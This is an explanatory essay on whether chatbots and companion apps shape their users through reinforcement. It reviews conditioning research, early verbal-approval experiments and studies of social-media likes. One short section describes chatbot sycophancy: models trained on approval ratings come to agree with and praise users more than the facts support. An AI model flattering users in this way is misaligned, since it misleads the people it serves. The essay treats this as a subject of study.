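# Measuring whether chatbots and AI companions shape their users through reinforcement

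## What it means for a chatbot to reinforce a user's behaviour

Reinforcement occurs when the consequences of an action make that action more frequent. Psychologists learned most of what they know about it from experiments with rats and pigeons, and writers have since applied the idea to slot machines, social media and now chatbots. A chatbot replies to nearly everything its user types, often with thanks, sympathy or praise. Each reply is a consequence of typing something, so it could change what the user types later, or how often. Whether it does so in practice is hard to establish.

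Suppose a woman opens a companion chatbot, one that serves an ongoing social or emotional relationship, at eleven every night. In March she wrote to it for ten minutes a night, and by June she was writing for an hour. Perhaps it helps her, because she sleeps badly, the conversation calms her, and she has got better at using it. Perhaps months of warm replies have trained a habit, so that she reaches for her phone when she gets into bed whether or not the conversation does her any good. Or perhaps her need has grown because her sister moved away in April, and she would lean on anything that answered at that hour. All three explanations could be partly true. The company sees only her engagement (measured use such as messages sent, session length and return visits), which would look much the same in each case.

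### Reinforcers and extinction

The vocabulary for describing reinforcement comes from operant conditioning, the study of how consequences change voluntary behaviour. B. F. Skinner, its main founder, described the basic experiment in his *American Scientist* article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957). A hungry pigeon stands in a box with a plastic disc on one wall. When it pecks the disc, a tray of grain comes within reach for about four seconds. A single delivery of grain straight after a peck makes the pigeon peck more often, and after a few more it pecks reliably. If the experimenter then disconnects the tray, pecking falls back to its old level or below it, a decline called extinction.

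A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. It is defined only by that effect, so a scolding that makes someone write more is a reinforcer, while praise that doesn't change a user's behaviour is not one for that user, however pleasant it is to read. Early experiments on conversation found that approval can reinforce what people say. Negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment, also strengthens behaviour, but by removing something unpleasant. If a nightly conversation with a chatbot ends an hour of loneliness, the relief may keep the user coming back, and flattery may have little to do with it.

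Hunger can also change how often an animal responds. On one of Skinner's schedules, the pigeon pecked faster as it grew hungrier, though the rule for earning grain had not changed. A bird that pecks more on Tuesday than on Monday may have learned something, or it may just be hungrier. Similarly, a user whose sister has moved away may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonelier, even if the chatbot has not reinforced the behaviour.

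Shaping has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, which credits Skinner with the first use of the word, gives the usual definition: differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. To get a pigeon to peck a spot, the trainer feeds it for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, then only for touching it. People who worry that chatbots shape their users usually mean a lasting change in a user's behaviour caused by how the system responds to it, whether or not anyone intended the change. Most of the evidence on chatbots concerns this looser sense.

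### Contingency

How much a reward can teach about an action depends on whether the reward would have come anyway. Psychologists call this dependence the contingency and usually measure it as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

The measure, ΔP, runs from +1, where the reward always follows the action and never comes without it, to −1, where the reward never follows the action and always comes without it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used it to design a key-pressing game in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. During training, a press brought a picture of coins with probability 0.6 and doing nothing brought no coins, so ΔP was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Later, a press still brought coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing now brought them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Pressing was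 rewarded as often as before but had become the worse choice, which a player could not discover by looking only at what followed a press.

Calculating ΔP for a chatbot requires specifying both the behaviour and the reward. Suppose a chatbot praises 90 per cent of messages in which a user describes a plan and 30 per cent of all other messages. ΔP for describing plans is the difference between these rates, 0.6. If the chatbot instead praises 90 per cent of all messages, whatever they contain, ΔP for describing plans is zero, and the praise gives the user no reason to describe more of them. ΔP for opening the app is high in both cases, because users receive no praise while the app is closed. Indiscriminate praise might therefore reinforce returning to the app without reinforcing any particular kind of message.

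### Schedules, and the slot machine comparison

A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which actions earn a reward and when. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of responses, as in piecework. On a variable-ratio schedule, that number varies around an average from one reward to the next. On an interval schedule, the first response after a fixed or varying time earns the reward. Schedules produce recognisable patterns of behaviour. Skinner's pigeons paused after each reward on a fixed ratio and then pecked fast, while on a variable interval they pecked at a steady rate.

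The best-known reinforcement schedules are variable-ratio ones, which the *American Scientist* article calls the heart of all gambling devices. Popular accounts of apps and chatbots tend to start from the idea that unpredictable rewards hook people. Part of this idea is well supported. Since the 1940s, laboratory studies have found a partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which behaviour lasts longer without reward if it was previously rewarded only some of the time. One explanation, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* reviews, is that someone used to being rewarded one time in ten needs many unrewarded tries to notice that the rewards have stopped.

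Evidence also suggests that animals prefer unpredictable schedules to predictable ones with the same average. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* (Doyle, Freeman and Huskinson, 2025) reviews experiments in which rhesus monkeys chose between two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine, one after a fixed number of presses and the other after a varying number. With an average of 100 presses, five of seven monkeys preferred the variable lever. With an average of 200, all six monkeys did. The review's favoured explanation is that delay reduces a reward's value, steeply at first and then more gradually. In its worked example, a reward worth 100 immediately is worth 30 after a delay of 25 units and 15 after a delay of 50. A schedule with a constant delay of 25 is therefore worth 30. A schedule with even odds of a delay of 0 or 50 has the same average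 delay but is worth (100 + 15)/2 = 57.5, because removing the delay adds more value than doubling it takes away.

Unpredictability makes more difference as the average delay grows, and less when rewards take little effort. In the studies Doyle and colleagues cover, it mattered most when each reward was small and took a lot of work. A message to a chatbot takes a few seconds to type and nearly always gets an answer. If the pattern carries over from monkeys taking cocaine to people talking with chatbots, which shouldn't be assumed, chatbots are at the end of the range where unpredictability matters least.

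Popular accounts make other mistakes too. The most striking example of persistence in Skinner's article is a pigeon that pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours after the grain had stopped. It had been trained on a fixed ratio of 900 pecks per reward, so its rewards were rare but regular. Haw (2008) points out that slot machines, strictly speaking, use random-ratio rather than variable-ratio schedules, because every play has the same chance of winning however long the losing streak. Psychology textbooks of the time still gave the slot machine as a typical variable-ratio example. The evidence that partial reinforcement keeps gamblers playing is also sparse, according to research cited in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*.

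The claim that partial reward strengthens behaviour more than full reward does also holds less widely than textbooks suggest. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) had 24 students choose repeatedly between two buttons, with the same total reward under the partial and full schedules. After rewards stopped, the students who had received partial rewards chose the button the rewards had promoted more often than the other students did. But they had chosen it less while the rewards were still coming, and that loss was much larger than the later gain. Similarly, in a field study Hochman and Erev cite, tree planters got less done under partial reward than under full reward. In their second experiment, partial reward reduced overall use of the promoted button when the other option was attractive and increased it when the other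 option was poor. A lonely person late at night may well have only poor alternatives to a chatbot, so partial reward could still strengthen their use of it.

In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) found that more frequent reward made responding harder to disrupt in a handful of students. This suggests that steady reward can also make behaviour persistent, and most chatbots can fairly be described as steady.

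In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, Morgan and Ackerman write that operant conditioning "can be observed" in conversational AI and that excessive praise keeps users talking. This argument looks premature. Their position paper includes no measurements of users and calls for studies that would provide them. The tone they describe is also consistently encouraging, which is much closer to continuous reinforcement than to the intermittent rewards of a slot machine.

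### Testing for a habit

Psychologists usually define a habit as a response that a cue triggers regardless of what the response now achieves. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter trains someone to act for a reward, makes the reward worthless or unpleasant, and checks whether the person keeps acting. The experimenter withholds the reward during the test so that the person can't learn anything new from it. The person should stop if they were acting to get the reward, but continue if the action is a habit.

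Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, ran the test on 107 students. Key presses earned pictures of gold bars or diamonds, both worth money. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Then a message announced that one of the two rewards, gold for example, would now cost them money. If repetition builds habits, the three-day group should have kept pressing for gold, but both groups cut back to a similar degree. The analysis put 71 students in a cluster that adjusted clearly and 36 in one that adjusted less. The 36 also rated the devalued reward more highly. Some of them had probably not understood that it had lost its value, so part of what looked like habit was people still trying to get something they wanted.

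The key-pressing game with coins gave a similar result. In the largest of their three experiments, with 147 students, Molinero and colleagues gave one cue four times as much training as another and then reversed the contingency. Before the reversal, players pressed in about 91 per cent of the one-second windows for both cues. Afterwards, they pressed in 40 per cent for the heavily trained cue and 38 per cent for the other. Players who kept pressing tended to believe it still worked. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people experimentally.

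People may still have habits despite these findings. Three days in a laboratory is short compared with months of using a phone, and Molinero and colleagues note that people do revert to old responses when they have only a few hundred milliseconds to choose. But repetition alone is weak evidence of a habit. Someone who keeps using a chatbot after it has stopped helping her may have a habit, or she may just think it still helps.

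### Two learners

Training also shapes the chatbot's replies. Developers train the underlying model to increase some quantity, called the training objective, such as approval ratings or conversation length. Human reactions are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would react, and use its predictions to score or train the chatbot. If the people giving ratings like agreement, the reward model will score agreement highly and the chatbot will gradually agree more. This can lead to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts support.

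The user and the model thus supply consequences for each other's behaviour through their reactions and replies. A model typically learns from the pooled reactions of a great many people, so any one person has little effect on it, while the user may be learning from this chatbot alone. An experiment can show that training on approval makes a model more flattering, but only data on users can show whether that flattery changes anyone's behaviour.

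Some adaptation needs no training. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that a chatbot with memory adjusts to its user, who by the five-hundredth exchange is dealing with a meaningfully different system from the one at the tenth. Their paper is theoretical, but the point complicates measurement. By June, the woman's chatbot has stored her sister's name and what keeps her awake. If she writes more than she did in March, that may be because the replies suit her better.

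### The trouble with helpfulness

A useful answer meets the definition of a reinforcer. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula, gets one that works and comes back the next week has undergone operant conditioning. So has someone who keeps a dictionary within reach. Every useful tool reinforces its own use, so we would learn very little from proving that a chatbot does.

The claims worth testing are narrower. One is that some feature other than usefulness, such as praise, adds to the behaviour. Another is that past use affects present use even when the present benefits are equal, which is habit formation in a broader sense than a cue-driven response. Testing either claim requires holding usefulness constant, which is difficult. If encouragement helps a discouraged student finish a thesis, for example, removing it makes the chatbot less useful. Asking users how helpful they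 found the replies doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may rate an answer as helpful when it flatters them.

Four questions follow, and they apply to any study of whether a chatbot is reinforcing its users' behaviour.

1. Does the reward depend on the behaviour? This calls for a named behaviour, a named reward and some estimate of both halves of ΔP. Counting how often praise follows a message gives only one half.

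2. Does the behaviour change more than it would under equally useful replies without that dependence? A rise over time can't answer this, because needs grow and chatbots adapt. A comparison group can, and the strictest kind is a yoked control, a participant who receives the same rewards at the same times as a partner, whatever he or she does.

3. Does the behaviour persist when the reward stops or loses its value? For praise, a researcher might switch it off, or tell users that everyone gets the same compliments, and then watch whether they still fish for them. The researcher would also have to check, person by person, that the news had sunk in.

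4. Does the behaviour conflict with what the user, on reflection, wants? This is a question about harm more than about learning, and it needs its own evidence, since people can come to want a thing more without liking it any better. The woman with the companion chatbot might look at her hour a night and be glad of it. Then even a thoroughly conditioned habit would be no great complaint against the chatbot, though it would be worth asking her again after a month without it.

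## Early experiments on approval and speech

In the 1950s, American psychologists began testing whether a listener's small signs of approval could change what a speaker says. Joel Greenspoon, a graduate student at Indiana University, was one of the first. The behavioranalysishistory wiki page *Greenspoon, Joel* traces his interest to Carl Rogers's non-directive therapy, in which the therapist tries not to steer the client. Greenspoon argued that the therapist's "um-hmm" steered the client anyway, by reinforcing whatever came before it. People now have much the same worry about chatbots that affirm what their users type.

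In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, Greenspoon (1955) had participants spend fifty minutes saying aloud all the words they could think of. After every plural noun, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" to one group, "huh-uh" to a second, and neither to a third. According to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, the approving "mmm-hmm" more than doubled the use of plural nouns, and the disapproving "huh-uh" reduced it.

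Plural nouns were a clever choice because people have no reason of their own to say "chairs" more often than "chair", and hearing "mmm-hmm" doesn't help them do anything. If they start using more plural nouns, usefulness can't explain the increase.

Other psychologists found the effect harder to produce. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* recounts how students in William Verplanck's introductory laboratory class failed to reproduce it often enough that he changed the procedure. Greenspoon had also reported that participants could describe neither the murmur nor the change in their own speech. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* repeated his task and found that most participants had noticed the murmur.

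### Agreement in ordinary conversation

Verplanck then studied the question outside the laboratory in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955). Seventeen students in his psychology of learning course held conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. They talked in student rooms and restaurants, and once over the telephone, about subjects from Marxism to Liberace. The students kept a tally disguised as doodles. They counted a statement as an opinion only if it began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe".

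Each conversation had three ten-minute phases. For 17 of the 24 people, the first phase was a baseline, which measures how someone behaves before any reward. During this phase, the student only asked a neutral question, such as "What did you say?", when the conversation slowed. In the second phase, the student reinforced every opinion by agreeing with it or paraphrasing it, and did not respond to other statements. The third phase was extinction, in which the reinforcement ended. Some students stopped responding altogether, and others disagreed with every opinion.

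The baseline lets an experimenter compare people with themselves, because some people are far more opinionated than others. The extinction phase shows whether the change depends on the reward. But a rise followed by a fall could also be the natural course of a half-hour chat, in which people warm up and then run out of things to say. To rule that out, students gave the other seven people agreement first, then silence, then agreement again.

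| Median share of statements that were opinions | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 people | 32% (baseline) | 56% (agreement or paraphrase) | 33% (silence or disagreement) |
| 7 people | 57% (agreement) | 30% (silence) | 60% (agreement) |

The total number of statements hardly changed, so reinforcement seemed to affect what people said rather than how much they talked. At these rates, someone who made 55 statements in each phase would go from about 18 opinions to 31 under reinforcement, then back to 18 when it stopped. Opinions made up a larger share of statements for all 24 people under reinforcement, and a smaller share for 21 of them afterward.

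Verplanck calculated the probability of 24 increases out of 24 by chance as (1/2)²⁴, or about one in 17 million. This treats the conversations as independent, although some students ran two of them. More importantly, it doesn't rule out biased counting. If the students tended to hear more opinions in the phase where they expected more, their counts would all err in the same direction, and the calculated probability would be just as small.

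It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the listener's approval and how much from their attention. In the second phase the student responded only to opinions, so approval and attention came together. Paraphrase, which need not express approval, raised the share of opinions about as much as agreement did on average, though it produced both the largest and the smallest individual changes. Attention may therefore have caused much of the increase.

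The extinction phase has a similar problem, because a friend who suddenly stops responding withdraws much more than approval. Seven people left or fell silent before the ten minutes were up, and some got angry. Disagreement also does more than withhold approval, since it gives people a reason to defend themselves or change the subject. Some people, when contradicted, began citing facts, which would lower the count of "I think" statements without making anyone less opinionated. A chatbot allows a better test, because a researcher can remove the praise and keep the answers.

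### The student experimenters

Verplanck wrote that the possibility that his students had made up their data could be "rejected without hesitation", citing their earlier work and the consistency of the results. He also doubted that expectations had distorted the counting, because some students had been openly sceptical beforehand. Still, only one student had managed to use a tape recorder, and Verplanck recommended repeating the study with recordings.

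In *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement*, Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and Goldiamond (1961) re-examined Verplanck's experiment, again using students as experimenters. Their students' figures also seemed to confirm the effect at first. But students who had learned a theory predicting the opposite result reported the opposite result, and later questioning revealed that many had invented data or departed from the instructions. Verplanck's main reason for trusting his students was that their results were consistent. The 1961 findings show that such consistency was poor evidence of honesty, though they don't prove that his students cheated.

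The task made shortcuts tempting because a student had to keep a friend talking for half an hour while classifying each sentence, watching the clock and disguising the tally, and then had to be rude for ten minutes. *Biasing Effects of Investigators* describes a study of survey interviewers that suggests such conditions encourage cheating. Researchers secretly planted actors among the people 15 interviewers were to question. Cheating was worst with an actor who played a hostile bigot and avoided answering, and four interviewers fabricated a great deal of what they reported.

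Honest experimenters can also bias results. The same work reports that recording errors in a small set of experiments favoured the researchers' hypotheses more than chance would predict. It also describes films in which 12 per cent of experimenters smiled at least once at their male participants and 70 per cent did so at their female ones. The smiles affected how participants responded. In an experiment on approval, an unplanned smile adds to the approval being studied.

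Verplanck's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how strongly agreement affects conversation, even though he planned the order of his phases well. Chatbot studies avoid some of these difficulties because software delivers the replies and stores every word. But someone still has to decide what counts as an opinion or as fishing for praise, and that person can be biased.

### The dispute over awareness

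Even with perfect counts, psychologists would have disagreed about what the participants had learned. Thaver (1966), in *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, sets out the two positions. On one view, a reinforcer strengthens a response directly, even if the speaker notices nothing. On the cognitive view, the speaker forms a hypothesis about what brings approval and acts on it if motivated to.

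Both early experiments filtered out people who had caught on, so the remaining participants' reports of noticing nothing are weaker evidence for direct strengthening than they seemed. Greenspoon questioned his participants briefly and dropped those who could state the link between the murmur and plural nouns. Verplanck's students broke off the experiment if the other person grew suspicious. Verplanck did have one piece of first-hand evidence, because an acquaintance who had heard him describe the study promptly tried it on him, and he showed the effect without realising it.

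Charles Spielberger, in *The role of awareness in verbal conditioning* (1962), questioned participants more thoroughly. He found that many more of them were aware of the link, and that the learning was concentrated among those who were. This suggests that the shorter interviews had missed what participants knew.

Don Dulany's subtler objection, in *Hypotheses and habits in verbal "operant conditioning"* (1961), was that a participant can hold a wrong hypothesis that still produces the rewarded behaviour. In an experiment that rewards plural nouns, for example, a man might say "spoons", hear "mmm-hmm" and conclude that he should stick to the same topic. He goes on to "forks" and "knives", so his plural nouns increase. When the experimenter asks about plurals, he truthfully replies that he never thought about them. The experimenter would then count him as an unaware learner, although he had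 been following a conscious rule.

Thorough interviews can suggest answers to participants through leading questions, such as whether they noticed when the experimenter said "mmm-hmm". And even if awareness and learning go together, learning may have come first, because people may notice that they have been saying a lot of plurals and only then work out why.

In *Verbal concept “Mediators” as simple operants*, Verplanck calls the dispute "a regrettable one" and holds that a change in behaviour is the evidence of conditioning, whatever participants say about it. He also complains that the standard experiments did not separate two other questions, whether a category such as plural nouns is a real unit of behaviour for the speaker and whether a murmur of approval remains reinforcing when repeated.

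He was right that reinforcement, defined by its effect on behaviour, doesn't require people to be unaware of it. Someone who works out that a chatbot is warmest about ambitious plans, and so brings it more of them, is responding to a reinforcer. But the two accounts predict different things if the user then learns that everyone gets the same praise. The behaviour should change quickly if the user was acting on a belief about what the praise meant, but persist for a while if the praise had strengthened it directly. For plural nouns, the evidence favours the cognitive account, which also fits the later key-pressing experiments, where people who kept pressing tended to believe that pressing was still rewarded.

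### Demand characteristics

Participants who work out what earns approval may also work out what the experimenter hopes to find. The psychologist Martin Orne, struck by how helpful his participants were, used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which people infer what a study is about and how they are expected to behave. As McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) summarise his explanation in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, participants believed in the importance of science and tried to advance it by playing the "good subject".

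Verbal conditioning experiments are hard to interpret because a participant may say more plural nouns either because the experimenter's murmur of approval is rewarding or because she has guessed the purpose and wants the experiment to succeed. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect the same effect outside the laboratory.

Chatbot studies face the same difficulty. Suppose researchers assign people at random to a warm chatbot or a neutral one for a month and ask every week how attached they feel. Randomisation cancels out any pressure that is the same in both groups, such as a general wish to seem cooperative. It doesn't cancel pressure that the treatment itself creates. If the warm chatbot is so effusive that its users guess the study is about attachment, while users of the neutral one guess nothing, then

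measured difference = effect of warmth + difference in demand

and the questionnaires can't separate the two terms. Usage logs help, because they don't rely on what people say about themselves. But people can also chat for longer because they think a good participant would.

It is uncertain how much demand characteristics affect behaviour outside laboratories. McCambridge and colleagues searched 3,505 references and found only seven studies designed to measure this, one of them an experiment. In one of the seven, staff told 14 young offenders in a corrections unit that researchers were observing them, and three of four recorded behaviours changed. Two of the changes partly lasted after the announced end of the study. Another study, attached to a trial on healthy eating, compared 58 students who had guessed the aim with 367 who hadn't and found no difference in the results they reported. McCambridge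 and colleagues judged most of this evidence weak and recommended that researchers stop using the term "demand characteristics" without qualification. Demand characteristics are therefore a possible explanation for a chatbot study's results, but a critic who proposes them needs to explain which cue would have pushed people in which direction.

### Controls that came out of the dispute

Later experiments included more comparisons. *Verbal conditioning with "positive" and "positive and negative" reinforcement* (1966) describes 20-minute sessions in which participants said single words. Nobody received a response for the first five minutes, which established each person's normal proportion of nouns for living things. One group then continued without reinforcement, a second heard "mmm-hmm" after each such noun, and a third heard both approving and disapproving sounds. The first group shows how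 much word choice changes over 20 minutes without reinforcement.

That group also hears no approval at all, though, and approval might make people more talkative or relaxed whatever it follows. To test whether it matters that approval depends on a particular behaviour, experimenters need a group that gets just as much approval without having to earn it. They can use yoked controls, who hear the murmurs their partners earned, or deliver murmurs at random. Hoover and Deitchman (1972) compared the two methods in a verbal conditioning task and found them equivalent. The random version is probably easier to arrange with a chatbot, because praise copied from someone else's conversation ("What a thoughtful plan!") would often make no sense as a reply.

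Researchers should check participants' awareness after measuring the behaviour, and ask an open question about the study's purpose before any specific ones, so that the interview doesn't reveal the hypothesis. The specific questions should also cover wrong guesses of the kind Dulany described. Whoever codes the transcripts should not know which group a participant was in.

Researchers can also measure the outcome where participants don't expect it. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues review, students in a trial of feedback about drinking later got a phone call for an apparently unrelated survey on parties at football stadiums, which included the same questions about alcohol. Their answers matched those they gave in the trial, but with 77 students the check could easily have missed a modest difference. A chatbot researcher could similarly look at how participants write to a different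 assistant weeks later, when they think the study is over, provided they agreed to that kind of follow-up at the start.

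## Reward learning in social media posting

Verplanck's students had to give approval and count its effects at the same time. On social media, other users give approval by liking a post, and the platform automatically records how many likes arrive and when the person posts again. Researchers can look for reinforcement in these records years later. The users didn't know they would be studied, so they had no reason to behave as they thought a researcher wanted, but the researchers can't control the rewards.

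*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers treated likes as the reward and the time between one post and the next as the response. If likes reinforce posting, people should post again sooner when they have been getting more likes.

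This prediction comes from a theory of how fast animals press levers. Acting quickly takes effort, but waiting delays the next reward, and the delay costs more when rewards are plentiful. In the model, posting after a gap of τ days has a total cost of

C/τ + R̄τ

where C is the person's sensitivity to effort and R̄ is the average reward rate so far. The first term shrinks as the gap grows and the second rises, so the total is lowest at τ = √(C/R̄). If C is 16 and R̄ is 1, the best gap is four days. If R̄ rises to 4, it is two days. The model doesn't assume that anyone works this out. A simulated user approaches the best gap by trial and error, adjusting a little after each post.

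Lindström and colleagues first ran a Granger test, which showed that past likes and past gaps between posts together predicted the next gap better than past gaps alone on all four sites. For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, the learning model described the timing of posts better than a model with a constant average pace. Gaps on Instagram were about 18 per cent, or eight hours, shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent.

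Something that increases both posting and likes could also explain these figures. A gardener whose roses bloom in June has more to photograph and prettier pictures, so she posts more often and gets more likes, although neither causes the other. The researchers adjusted for the weekday and for how many posts the person had already made, but neither adjustment removes the effect of the roses blooming. A Granger test could also be misleading, because her likes in the first week of June would help to predict how often she posts in the second.

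To test causation, the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the likes appeared to come from other participants. Half the people started with the lower rate and the rest with the higher. Gaps between posts were 10.9 per cent longer when posts received fewer likes (p = 0.013). Because the researchers set the number of likes, better memes can't explain the difference.

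However, the experiment varied the size of the reward but not whether it depended on posting, and it had no yoked controls. People may therefore have posted more simply because getting many likes made the session feel livelier.

In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) later fitted the same model to 16,613 Instagram users and found that adolescents adjusted to likes at a 44 per cent higher rate than adults. However, individuals varied so much that the two groups overlapped almost entirely (d = 0.08). In an experiment with 194 other people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults', but it did not affect the two groups' posting speed differently, even though the difference in the logs was in posting speed.

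### Seven explanations for the pace of posting

A model that assumes a constant posting pace is easy to outperform. People also post out of habit, so someone may post often this week simply because she posted often last week. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, accounted for this possibility in their analysis of 2,696 Twitter users. The users had filled in a happiness questionnaire on a University of Pennsylvania website and given their Twitter names. Turner and colleagues took each person's posts from the six months on either side of the questionnaire and kept only people with at least 80 posts. They merged posts made within five minutes of each other because likes would have had little time to arrive in between.

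The researchers developed their analysis on a discovery sample of 1,138 people. They then preregistered it, publicly recording their hypotheses and methods before running the tests on the remaining 1,558 people, the confirmatory sample. With seven models and many possible definitions of reward, a researcher who can keep adjusting the analysis will eventually find a pattern in almost any dataset, but such a pattern will usually fail to appear in the second sample.

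Each of the seven models gives a rule for the expected gap before a person's next post. Three don't use likes. In one the gap is constant, in another it drifts gradually over time, and in the third, the habit model, it follows the person's own recent gaps. Two models use only likes, and the last two combine likes with habit. In each of these pairs, one model has a single learning rate and the other has separate rates for pleasant surprises and disappointments.

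Reward learning works through a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected:

prediction error = likes received − expected likes

new expected likes = old expected likes + α × prediction error

The learning rate, α, determines how much one post changes the expectation. Suppose a woman expects 4 likes, her learning rate is 0.25 and her next post gets 12. The prediction error is 8, so her expectation rises to 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6. If the post after that also gets 12 likes, the error shrinks to 6 and her expectation rises to 7.5.

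The model then turns the expectation into a pace:

reward-based gap = C / expected likes

If C, the effort of posting quickly, is 24 for this woman, the first post with 12 likes shortens her reward-based gap from 24/4 = 6 days to 24/6 = 4 days.

The habit part has its own update rule, in which likes play no role:

new habitual gap = old habitual gap + αₐ × (actual gap − old habitual gap)

Here αₐ is the action learning rate. A low value means that the habitual gap reflects a long stretch of past behaviour, and a high value means that it mostly reflects the last few posts. A habit weight, w, between 0 and 1, combines the two parts:

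expected gap = w × habitual gap + (1 − w) × reward-based gap

If the woman's habitual gap is 6 days and her habit weight is 0.5, her expected gap after the popular post is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 days. With a habit weight of 0.9 it would be 5.8 days, so the extra likes would hardly matter. The actual gap varies randomly around this average, so she might post again after two days or after ten. If she posts after two days and αₐ is 0.25, her habitual gap falls from 6 days to 5, however many likes she gets.

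"Habit" here therefore means only a tendency to keep to one's recent pace, a weaker sense than in outcome devaluation tests. Someone who posts during her lunch break because that is when she is free would also look habitual.

Turner and colleagues scored each model on how well it fitted each person's data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two mixed models did best in both samples. The one with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises did better in the discovery sample and the simpler one did better in the confirmatory sample, so there is little evidence that people learn differently from good and bad surprises. The mixed models also did best when the researchers counted retweets instead of likes as the reward, and they fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model.

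### Testing the models by simulation

A comparison like this only ranks the seven models, so one would come first even if all of them were badly wrong. Simulation provides a separate check. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* explains that researchers can reject a model, at least in its current form, if its simulations fail to reproduce an effect seen in real behaviour. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends looking for effects that researchers can measure without relying on any of the models.

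If people learn from likes, a post that gets more likes than expected should make the next gap between posts shorter than the last. To test this, Turner and colleagues calculated the surprise for each post as its likes minus the average likes on the ten preceding posts. They then calculated the slope, β, relating this surprise to the change in gap that followed, with both measured in standard deviations for each user. A negative β means that people post faster after getting more likes than expected.

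Next they used each model to generate posts for 1,558 simulated users, with the settings that best fitted the real people, and calculated β again.

| Source of the posts | What determines the expected gap | β |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pace | A constant | about 0 |
| Changing pace | Gradual drift | about 0 |
| Habit | Own recent gaps | about 0 |
| Reward learning | Expected likes | −0.050 |
| Reward learning, two rates | Expected likes | −0.041 |
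| Reward learning and habit | Both | −0.011 |
| Reward learning and habit, two rates | Both | −0.016 |
| Real users | | −0.031 |

Only the models with reward learning produced faster posting after more likes than expected. Real users also posted faster in this situation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope β from −0.035 to −0.027. This rules out the three models that ignore likes, whatever their ranking. Turner and colleagues had preregistered the slope but not its use to reject models, so they describe that use as exploratory.

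A slope of −0.031 means that if a post gets one standard deviation more likes than expected, the change in gap is lower by about 0.03 standard deviations. This small slope is compatible with likes having a considerable influence on a person's average pace. Even simulated users who respond only to likes reach just −0.050, because the models draw every gap at random around its average and this noise hides most of the signal.

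In the simulation, the top-ranked model's slope is only about a third of the real one, so the model seems to understate how much likes matter. Turner and colleagues suggest that people may also learn in ways the model omits, such as by working out how the timing of their posts affects the likes they get.

It is less clear that the test shows reinforcement. In all three rejected models, likes have nothing to do with the pace of posting. Rejecting them shows that the two are connected, but not that likes cause the change in pace. For example, a football fan who comments on a cup final might get more likes than usual because many people are watching, and post again soon because the match is still going on. He would contribute to a negative slope even if he never looked at his likes. Merging posts made within five minutes of each other removes only some of this effect.

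People returning after a break could create the same pattern. Suppose someone who usually posts every two days stops for fourteen, then returns with a post that gets many likes because her friends have missed her. If she posts again two days later, her gap has shrunk from fourteen days to two right after she got more likes than expected, but only because she has returned to her usual schedule. The models assume that likes don't depend on how long a person has waited to post, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is probably untrue. The Granger test in the Instagram study is less vulnerable to this problem because it takes earlier gaps into account.

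Lindström and colleagues' meme experiment shows that likes can speed up posting when nothing else changes, and the logs show that a similar pattern is common among thousands of people over months or years. The argument depends on both findings, since neither would be very convincing alone.

### Frequent posters and wellbeing

People who posted more often looked more habitual. They had higher habit weights and lower action learning rates, the latter meaning that their pace reflected a longer stretch of their past behaviour. Both associations were modest (standardised slopes of 0.11 and 0.25) and remained after adjusting for the number of posts. Frequent posters were no slower than others to update their expectations about likes. Older people also had slightly higher habit weights than younger people, and men than women, though the latter difference only just passed the more lenient statistical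 test that the researchers had preregistered.

A comparison between people can't establish that frequent posting turns into a habit. People with steady routines may post more in the first place. A daily poster's pace could also look more stable for a purely statistical reason, which is that less happens to her between posts. Ten daily posts cover less than a fortnight, during which her job, health and mood probably stay much the same, while ten weekly posts cover more than two months.

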